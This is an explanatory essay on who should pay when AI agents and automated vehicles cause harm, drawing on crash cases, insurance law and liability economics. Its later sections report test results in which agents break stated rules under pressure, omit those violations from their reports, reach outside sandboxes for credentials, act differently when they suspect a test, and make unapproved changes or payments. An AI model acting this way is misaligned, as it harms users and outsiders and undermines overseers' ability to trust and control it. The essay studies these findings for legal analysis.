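One developer could spend $5 million on a system that immediately shares every lesson among its agents, which would cut the harm they cause to $100,000. The fund would save about $99 million, but that saving would be spread over 100 developers. The developer's bill would fall by only about $1 million, so it would lose about $4 million by making its agents far safer.

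The usual answer is to base contributions partly on each firm's record, as American workers' compensation insurance does for larger employers. A simple version is

contribution = Z × own losses + (1 − Z) × average losses,

where Z is a number between 0 and 1. With Z at 0.3, the developer's bill would fall by about $30 million, and the new system would easily pay for itself. Setting Z at 1 would give the strongest incentive, but then a small developer could be ruined by one unlucky accident, which is what a fund is supposed to prevent. Insurers usually give more weight to a firm's own record as it grows longer. A new developer has no record, so its charge would have to depend on what its agents can do and how it tested them.

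In an essay that the Federal Register summarises, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the main point of compensating research subjects is that having to pay would make researchers weigh risks more carefully. He treated the help to the injured as a welcome side effect. But he ended up preferring review committees to a compensation fund as a way to control research. A regulator could require both for the riskiest trials.

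Basing a developer's contributions to the fund on its record also gives it a reason to hide accidents. A contractor who finds an empty folder may never learn that an agent emptied it, and the developer's charge stays lower when nobody files a claim. The fund could charge extra for harm that the developer knew about but didn't report. If outsiders uncover one hidden accident in four, the charge for each one they uncover would have to be more than four times the usual charge to make hiding accidents more expensive than reporting them.

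## How road testing of automated vehicles has divided the cost

A compensation fund for AI agents is still a proposal, but companies have been testing automated cars on public roads since 2009. Some of the tests have killed or injured people who had no part in them. In the three best-documented crashes, a company employee was supposed to be watching one car, a customer was supposed to be watching another, and the third had no one assigned to watch it.

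| Crash | Supervisor in the car | Who paid the victims | Time since the crash | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | Uber's employee | Uber, an undisclosed sum | Under two weeks | Settlement |
| Tesla, Key Largo, April 2019 | Tesla's customer | The customer, an undisclosed sum; a jury also awarded $243 million against Tesla | Over six years to the verdict, now under appeal | Settlement with the customer; defective product for Tesla |
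| Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023 | Nobody | Cruise, reportedly $8–12 million | About seven months at most | Settlement |

### An employee at the wheel

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious crashes, found that Uber had not designed the software to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The employee in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down, and police concluded that she had been streaming a television show.

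Uber may never have programmed its software to expect people to cross roads where they shouldn't, though every driver knows they do. The company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. It had little to gain from a trial, because as Vasquez's employer it would be liable for her carelessness whatever a court thought of the software. Arizona law might have reduced an award because Herzberg crossed in the wrong place, but wouldn't have eliminated it.

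In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Other prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB had listed her inattention first among the causes of the crash, but it also blamed Uber's weak safety oversight. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months before the crash. Having an employee at the wheel made it easy for the family to get money from Uber, and probably made it easier for Uber to avoid criminal blame.

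### A customer at the wheel

Tesla sells driver-assistance software to the public and requires the buyer to supervise it. It states in its manuals that the features don't make the car autonomous and that the driver remains responsible. Tesla warned early testers of a later product, Full Self-Driving, more bluntly that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Like beta terms for other software, these warnings don't bind people outside the car.

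On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He reached for it with his foot on the accelerator, and the car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. The Key Largo case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, was different because the victims were third parties.

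They alleged three design defects. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for, checked their attention only through the steering wheel, and didn't make the car brake for objects outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla liable but put 67% of the responsibility on McGee, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. Applying those shares to the full damages, which the law firm Hanson Bridgett lists, gives these amounts:

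| | Full damages | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.0 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129.0 million | $86.4 million | $42.6 million |

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In Florida, each defendant in a case like this pays only its own share, so the victims can't collect McGee's $86.4 million from Tesla. McGee settled before the trial, and few drivers could pay close to that much. At the time, Florida didn't require most drivers to insure against injuring other people. Without the punitive award, the victims would probably recover well under half of what the jury thought they had lost.

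Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented it. Tesla added that the victims' experts hadn't identified any car of that year with all three features they wanted. That answer seems weak for two of the features, because General Motors had sold a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and watched the driver's eyes with a camera. The NTSB had also urged Tesla in 2017 to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, so Tesla didn't need the crash to discover this limit. It is harder to say whether either feature would have stopped a driver who was pressing the accelerator.

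Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, says a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for phantom threats and cause a collision behind it. This is a reasonable objection to the third feature.

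The amount is also in dispute. Florida's attorney general has filed a brief asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce the total to about $170 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. Tesla has also argued for $23 million in compensatory damages and at most the same amount in punitive damages, for a maximum of $46 million. That is less than the $60 million settlement offer that Tesla rejected before the trial (Electrek, 2026). The appeal is still pending, more than seven and a half years after the crash.

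### Nobody at the wheel

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, as Cruise had designed it to do after some collisions. The car dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet.

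This is probably the closest automated driving has come to the robot case. A human driver who had just run someone over would find out where the victim was before moving the car, even without a traffic rule requiring it. Cruise had programmed its software to clear the road but hadn't covered this exception. The next month it recalled 950 cars to make them stay in place after such a crash.

Press reports in May 2024 put Cruise's settlement with the woman at $8 million to $12 million, but the company hasn't published the amount. She might have received less at trial. She had entered the crosswalk against the light, the driver who fled had caused the first impact, and in California a defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

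Cruise also paid three penalties: $112,500 to California's utilities commission; $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator; and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors. All three concerned Cruise's failure to fully disclose the dragging to officials, and none of the money went to the woman. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

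### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had designed its cars to do this and also to avoid getting in the way of buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of how the instruction to keep out of the way came to override the instruction to stay stopped.

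A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new software, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a correction on all the affected cars between November 5 and 17, finishing 56 days after the first case. Police or school authorities issued 12 citations during those 56 days. On December 2, Waymo decided to formally recall the software, covering 3,067 vehicles.

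In the earlier example of 1,000 office agents, sharing spread each lesson to every copy. A shared update can also remove a learned boundary from every copy just as quickly. Here, an update spread a mistake to a whole fleet that, by Waymo's account, hadn't behaved this way before.

Austin's school district counted 19 violations that school year, and one of the cars passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district wrote in a letter, described by The Robot Report, that five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Texas officials asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district had counted 20 violations by early January,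 according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

The violations continued. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five human drivers passed the same bus. The car checked first, as a cautious agent should, but the worker's answer was wrong. The recall had dealt with a different fault, so it could hardly have prevented this violation.

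On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing its correction (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has had no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*). Both statements can be true, since a violation doesn't always lead to a citation and schools close for the summer. NHTSA will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but has not yet reached a finding. The NTSB's preliminary report in March did not determine the causes either.

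The Texas Transportation Code states the rule about school buses, and learner drivers have to know it. Waymo may not have specified which of its two instructions should take priority when they conflicted, but the law had already settled that. A developer therefore can't reasonably describe these violations as an unavoidable result of learning where the limits are. A company that obeys a rule imperfectly may still break it less often than human drivers do, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall.

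Schoolchildren bore the risk. Waymo reported no collisions from the software fault and nobody was hit in the January incident, so no child had an injury claim. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the driver for traffic offences, and the fine for a first offence of passing a school bus is $500 to $1,250. Even at the maximum, fines for 20 violations would total $25,000. Waymo could easily have lost more than that in fares by keeping its cars away from school buses for several months.

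Waymo has accepted that kind of cost in other cases. It recalled its software twice in 2026, once because cars might not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) and again because they might drive into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA records that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy for the construction zone problem. That put the cost of the remaining learning on Waymo and its customers rather than on road workers.

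### Who has to have the money ready

California doesn't let a company test automated cars on public roads until it proves that it could pay $5 million in damages. It can do so with insurance, a bond or proof that it can insure itself. An ordinary driver in the state needs only $30,000 of cover for one person's injuries. The rule makes it less likely that a small start-up will be unable to pay a judgment, but the Cruise settlement alone exceeded $5 million, and the full damages in *Benavides* were more than 25 times that amount. The rule also doesn't change who is liable, so an injured person still has to settle or prove a case.

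Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person first. The victim doesn't have to show that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the developer.

Suppose a driverless car injures a cyclist whose losses come to £200,000, and the cyclist was a quarter to blame. The insurer pays £150,000. If it can prove that the developer was negligent or sold a defective product, it gets that money back from the developer. If nobody else was at fault, the insurer recovers the money through everyone's premiums. The insurer and the developer still argue about the software, but both have lawyers and access to the data, and the cyclist doesn't have to wait for the result.

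Under the Act, the insurer owes nothing to a person in charge of the car if the accident happened wholly because they carelessly let it drive itself when it shouldn't have. The insurer can also refuse or reduce cover for an owner who failed to install an update they knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. The victim must still show that the automated car at least partly caused the accident, and it isn't clear what that requires when a car driving properly hits someone who steps out in front of it.

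The Act also applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves, and the government plans to have the full approval system running in the second half of 2027. A test car with a supervising driver stays under ordinary motor insurance, where the victim normally has to prove fault. But that insurance is compulsory in Britain and has no upper limit for injuries. If McGee's crash had happened there, his insurer would have owed Angulo and the Benavides family full compensation, and the insurer would have had to handle any dispute over Tesla's 33% share.

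### Claims per million miles

Insurance claims are a useful measure here because they count harm for which somebody asked for payment. Employees of Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, have published two studies comparing liability claims against Waymo's driverless cars with claims against human drivers in the same areas. The table gives claims per million miles. The rates for 2024 are calculated from the number of claims in the study.

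| Study | Driverless miles | Property damage, Waymo | Property damage, humans | Injury, Waymo | Injury, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.8 million | 0.78 | 3.26 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2024 | 25.3 million | 0.36 | 3.08 | 0.08 | 1.03 |

In the 2024 study, Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in injury claims, even though two is a small number. If injury claims arrive at random, a count of two is consistent with a true average of up to about seven over the same distance, still far below 26. The cars also did better than recent human-driven models with modern safety equipment.

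Neither study is independent, since Waymo supplied the data on its own cars and its employees helped write both. The studies provide little evidence about deaths, because American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. They also omit dangerous behaviour that hurts no one, so all 20 violations that Austin's schools counted could have happened without adding a claim to the table.

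Results for cars that customers supervise are much less encouraging. In 2024 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which American insurers fund, and its sister organisation examined partly automated cars from Nissan and BMW and found little evidence that the automation prevented crashes. Trained employees may supervise better than customers. The 2023 Waymo study also covered 35 million miles of testing with a specialist behind the wheel, and claims were again well below the rate for human drivers. The comparison is rough because the employees supervised a different system on different roads.

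### What office agents lack

Much of what works in these arrangements depends on conditions specific to road testing. A car company usually introduces its service in one city at a time, and in California it needs a permit that the state can withdraw, as it did with Cruise. No agency licenses an office agent to work in one shared folder and not in another. When a car hits someone, there is a victim, a place and often a video. Cameras on school buses revealed even the near misses in Austin, whereas the contractor in the file case has only an empty folder as evidence.

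Nobody has to buy insurance before giving an agent access to files, either, so there is no insurer to pay the contractor first. Making insurance compulsory would be harder than it was for cars. Swiss Re's 2024 comparison drew on about 500,000 claims from more than 200 billion miles of human driving. No insurer has a similar record of how often office workers delete other people's files, and it isn't obvious what unit would replace the mile. Counting tasks would ignore differences in risk, since a thousand tasks that involve renaming photographs are much less risky than ten that involve clearing out a shared drive.

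The pavement robot is somewhere in between. Its accidents are visible and a town can restrict its routes, but motor insurance laws often don't apply to it because it isn't a motor vehicle. Some American states have filled this gap. Florida, for example, requires a delivery robot's operator to carry at least $100,000 of liability cover. That would probably cover treatment for the pedestrian's wrist and her lost wages, though she would still have to show that somebody was at fault.

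## Who could have foreseen the boundary or stated it most cheaply

Whether anyone was at fault for the pedestrian's broken wrist depends partly on what they could have foreseen. The robot's developer must have known that its robots would miss some local customs, which is a reason to make the developer pay. But it had never heard of the custom at this driveway, which is a reason to excuse it.

### Foreseeing some breach and foreseeing this one

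The legal rules require different amounts of foresight.

| Rule | Foresight that matters |
|---|---|
| Implied assumption of risk | The user knew of the particular danger |
| Negligence | The defendant could have foreseen this kind of harm |
| Design defect in the US | The maker could have foreseen a risk that a safer design would have reduced |
| Development-risk defence in the EU | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
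| One-bite rule | The keeper knew of a dangerous tendency |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity's general danger was foreseeable |
| No-fault compensation | None |

Negligence is in the middle, because courts require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that nobody could have expected, which badly burned a boy. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. But in *Doughty v Turner* (1964), where a cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals and caused an eruption, England's Court of Appeal rejected the injured worker's claim, although a splash had been foreseeable.

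If a court follows *Hughes*, the contractor in the cache variation need only show that agents foreseeably destroy work people need and that the developer left out a worthwhile general precaution, such as the 30-day recycle bin. The contractor doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted a program that keeps finished work in a cache. Failing to protect that particular folder could have been careless only for someone who knew about the program.

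Anat Lior argues that failures of AI systems to do what people want are foreseeable as a class, even when particular failures aren't. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this helps establish a duty of care but says it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties. Jurors may not distinguish between foreseeing the class and foreseeing the particular failure. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

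### How often agents cross limits in tests

Developers can hardly deny the first kind of foresight. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter gave 16 models 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. On the 56 tasks that risked irreversible harm, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 50%. The test was deliberately hard. The agents couldn't ask questions, and the researchers discarded any task that every model passed. Some failures were harmless, such as leaving a sound setting wrong. Newer models probably do better, though GPT-5.1 scored less than half as high as GPT-5.

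Limits that call for judgement seem to be harder for AI agents to follow than numerical ones. In the simulated economic tasks of *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), GPT-5.4 broke numerical rules in 3.5% of cases and privacy limits in 33%. GLM-5 broke them in 2.7% and 41.7% of cases, respectively.

Agents also break rules they have read. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in 97 office scenarios where the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, such as a ban on deleting mailboxes needed for a lawsuit. The table shows how often the agents broke the same rules, depending on where the rules appeared.

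| | User stated the rule | Rule was in an internal document |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Run with pressure to finish the task | 8.5% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In those cases, a developer can't argue that nobody could have known the limit. Violation rates would probably be lower in an ordinary office, where rules seldom make a task impossible and an agent can usually ask somebody. Rates for document rules under pressure ranged from 1.0% to 89.7% across models, so a firm can avoid many breaches by choosing its model carefully.

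### From test rates to real use

Anthropic deliberately weakens a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach, and tests whether its models stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, much more than the 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

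These figures probably describe different steps in the same kind of test. In *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, 杨 (2026) explains that Anthropic separates reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable basis for thinking it was allowed. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the first figure was 21% to 32% and the last was 0.6% to 1.6%. For Mythos 5, the last figure was 25.8%. In court, the contractor's expert could cite the first measure and the developer's expert the last, and both would be quoting correctly.

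These figures come from scenarios that Anthropic designed to be tempting, with its product safeguards switched off, so they don't measure how often an agent misbehaves in an office. The models may also have suspected a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. Anthropic has published little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse. In simulated replays of earlier incidents, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying those results to the real world.

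The setting can change the rate of unsanctioned actions by a factor of thousands. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs in the British test. Anthropic also reviewed its own tests and found break-ins in only six of 141,006 runs, or 0.004%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026). Most of the runs in Anthropic's own tests probably gave the model no way to reach a real target.

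Figures from monitored use are more informative. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions, taken to finish the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a completion is one model response and a task takes 40 of them (the median in Lee and colleagues' runs under pressure), these actions could occur in up to 0.4% of tasks, or 4,000 in every million. A developer with those numbers can foresee that breaches will happen, but not which folder they will happen in.

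### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi proposed a test that depends less on foresight. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it at the least expense. In 1972 he and Jon Hirschoff refined the test, arguing that a court should ask who was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result.

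The Hand formula requires a court to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost, while Calabresi's test only requires it to choose who should make that decision. If that party decides the precaution is too expensive, it skips it and pays for the accidents. The court therefore doesn't need to know the probability of losing the contractor's files, which nobody could estimate in the cache variation.

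In the file case, four parties might have foreseen the boundary or stated it most cheaply. Suppose the developer has 10,000 customer firms, and 1,000 of them let an outside contractor keep oddly named files in a shared folder. The costs below are invented.

- The developer could make the agent ask before every permanent deletion. This costs $200,000 to build, plus $150 a year at each firm for the time employees spend answering 300 questions.
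- The firm could narrow the agent's permissions so that it can't delete the contractor's files. This takes an administrator an hour, or $60.
- The user could add a sentence about those files to each request. At 50 cents a time and 200 requests a year, this costs $100.
- The contractor could keep a backup for $120 a year.

The cheapest candidate depends on how many people share the limit. The next table gives first-year totals for three kinds of limit, assuming all the precautions work equally well.

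| Limit | Developer | Firms | Users | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local custom: these odd-looking files are in use | $1.7 million | **$60,000** | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Common sense: don't permanently delete the only copy of somebody's work | **$200,000** | $600,000 | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Law: don't break through a lock to reach files | **$200,000** | $5 million | $1 million | $3 million |

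The local custom matters at only 1,000 firms, but the developer doesn't know which ones, so its agent must ask at all 10,000. The other two limits apply at every firm, with one outsider at risk per firm. The developer can train and test the agent once to check for backups or respect locks, and the agent doesn't need to ask any questions. For the legal limit, the table's figures are based on the assumption that each firm would need a $500 sealed workspace, or each outsider a $300 lock that a skilled agent can't break.

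The firm should therefore pay when the limit is its own custom, and the developer should pay when the limit is one everyone shares. The file case involves both kinds of limit, because the firm knew whose files were in the folder, but an agent that permanently deletes files without checking for a copy lacks common sense.

The firm's advantage could be larger still, because one standing instruction to the agent can replace 200 separate reminders. 杨 reports that in Anthropic's sandbox tests, describing the limits and telling the model to stop and report when it lacked permission cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. The results from Lee and colleagues suggest putting such a rule in the agent's instructions rather than the staff handbook, though enforcing it through permissions is safer than either.

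The ranking for local customs would change if more firms had them. If all 10,000 firms had a folder like this, narrowing permissions would cost $600,000, and asking first would be cheaper as long as the agent asked fewer than 80 questions a year at each firm. A recycle bin might be cheaper than either. If storing deleted files for 30 days costs $4 a year per firm, the total is $40,000, the same as the contractor's single loss. The bin would protect even the work in the cache, but it couldn't undo a payment or a collision.

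A court could reasonably reduce the contractor's award for not having a backup, which is cheap and also protects against theft and fire. But the contractor was in a poor position to weigh the risk because nobody had told them about the agent, which the firm could have done with one email.

### Dividing the cost by control

Calabresi's test usually picks one party, though several may have contributed to the harm. Yao proposes dividing liability according to who controlled the step that caused the damage. A court would examine the log and ask four questions:

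1. Did a person give the agent a goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay that, but eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, because Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose the means. The developer, the tool provider or the deployer may then be liable if the agent could commit him to large payments without a spending cap or a confirmation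 step. Heyneman's share of the liability would grow if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to spend.

If an agent abandons its user's goal, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. In the file case, the agent deleted files to tidy the folder, so that rule wouldn't apply. The employee would probably owe nothing. The developer would owe more if it had provided no confirmation step, and the firm would owe more if it had switched one off. Treating the agent as the firm's employee would instead put the whole loss on the firm.

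Yao doesn't explain how to turn these answers into percentages, but juries already divide fault without a formula, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and its customer. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*. They argue that an agent's choices become so entangled with its user's that nobody can reliably separate them, and they would replace the search for causes with strict liability or no-fault schemes. Their argument is convincing for a long research project in which user and agent keep reacting to each other, but less convincing for a deleted folder, where a good log can show who gave the instruction, who granted access and whether anybody approved the deletion.

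### When the log is missing

All this depends on a log that one of the defendants probably controls. Yao would treat missing or selective records as evidence of a defective design. Courts could then presume that the missing records were unfavorable to the party that controlled the logging, or require that party to disprove the claim. Courts can already draw a similar inference when someone destroys evidence, but Yao's proposal also covers a company that never recorded anything.

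The agent's own account is a poor substitute, because Lee and colleagues found that agents' final reports often left out the violation. The presumption also follows Calabresi's reasoning by putting the risk of missing evidence on the party that could have preserved it most cheaply. But it would be unfair if the records were missing because a user had exercised a legal right to have them deleted. It could also encourage companies to store everything an agent reads, including outsiders' private files. A narrower duty to record deletions, payments, permissions and approvals would avoid most of that problem.

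### Evidence that would settle the matter

Real costs could replace the invented ones in the table. Developers could publish the number of breaches per million tasks, sorted by type of limit and by whether anyone had stated it. Developers are usually the cheapest avoiders if most breaches involve common sense or law, and deployers usually are if most involve local customs. A sample of logs from real breaches would show how often somebody in the firm already knew of the limit.

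We also lack a figure for how much of a burden asking first imposes and how much harm it prevents. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) describes a small trial of an airline customer service agent that had to get an explicit yes before changing a booking. The first time it asked, simulated customers told it to get on with the job. Standard agents made changes without a yes in 13 of 50 tasks with one model and in 29 of 128 runs with another. There were no such changes when the software withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer said yes.

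The restricted version completed 22 of the 50 tasks, and the standard agent completed 20. In the 128 runs, the restricted version completed 105 and the standard agent 112. Neither difference was statistically significant. The zero isn't surprising, because the software and the scoring used the same definition of a yes. The more useful result is that asking first did little to reduce the amount of work completed. In one set of runs, the benchmark's usual scoring gave full marks to eight of the 13 tasks with unapproved changes, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted. A company that checks only outcomes would miss such breaches.

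A better trial would randomly assign real offices either agents that ask before deleting anything permanently or agents that don't, then count lost files, the time employees spend answering, and the approvals they give without looking. If agents cause damage in 0.4% of tasks and asking first halves that rate, the trial would need about 12,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more tasks if accidents cluster in a few offices, but a large developer could still run it easily.

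## Whether liability makes learning safer, slows it, or leaves victims unpaid

Making the cheapest cost avoider pay prevents accidents only if the prospect of paying changes what that party does, and it helps the victim only if the party still has money when payment is due. Economists have studied how liability affects companies in several older industries, and the results vary a good deal by industry.

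### Evidence from older industries

In theory, liability could increase or reduce research. A company might look for a safer design to avoid claims, or drop a product because no design would be safe enough to make money. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found signs of both. They compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using the cost of product liability insurance to measure the claims each could expect. At the average level of liability costs, companies spent 15% more on research, relative to sales, than they would have without those costs. At very high levels, liability reduced innovation.

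Most of those manufacturers made established products, and their insurers could draw on years of claims. A developer whose agent is still learning has no such record, so nobody can tell which of the two effects would apply to it.

The clearest evidence that liability can stop useful work comes from medical implants. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke up inside patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars a year on them. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this.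 Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while patents in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not change significantly.

When a deployer that built a product on a model goes bankrupt, the developer that sold it cheap access to the model is in a similar position to DuPont. But DuPont could stop supplying implant makers and lose few sales, whereas agents are a main business for the large AI companies. A developer that hosts its own agents can also correct every copy, while DuPont couldn't inspect or repair an implant once it was in a patient. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most claims over harm from implants, which helped keep the materials available but didn't help patients whose implant maker had gone bankrupt.

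Lawsuits can also affect which products companies release. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo found that leading medical device companies became less likely to introduce new products when they faced lawsuits, as did their competitors in the same device category. Other categories were unaffected, and the companies didn't slow their patenting. If AI developers reacted in the same way, they would keep inventing but release fewer agents of the type that had led to claims. That could leave some unstated boundaries undiscovered, because they come to light only in use. However, a count of new products can't show whether the missing ones would have done more good than harm.

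The same two economists found a different effect for the liability of people who use devices. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) reports that medical device patenting fell after American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. A likely reason is that a hospital facing less liability has less reason to buy safer equipment. Making deployers pay for their agents' accidents might likewise increase demand for agents that ask before deleting things.

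Vaccines are the usual example of liability driving companies away. In 1984 two of the three American suppliers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine stopped selling it, at least for a time. By 1986 the third, Lederle, was charging $11.40 a dose and setting aside $8 of that for lawsuits. Congress then moved most claims to the compensation programme. The economist Amy Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), found that companies started about two and a half times as many clinical trials of vaccines against the diseases affected by this law and two later policies. The later policies worked by increasing demand for vaccines, so the change in liability can't explain the whole rise. The shortage involved an old vaccine with familiar side effects, so it is weak evidence about a product whose dangers nobody has yet discovered.

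Small aircraft are even less like a learning agent. A 1994 law barred most claims against the makers of small planes more than 18 years old, by which time a manufacturer has usually had plenty of time to learn about a design. American manufacturers' shipments of private and business planes rose from 928 that year to 2,816 in 2000, though a strong economy helped. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that the probability of an accident in the older planes fell by about 13.6% once the manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners flew less at night, filed more flight plans and retired some old planes. A user who can't sue may therefore take more care, for example by backing up files before giving an agent access to them, but a pedestrian has no such control over a robot.

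### What AI companies have done so far

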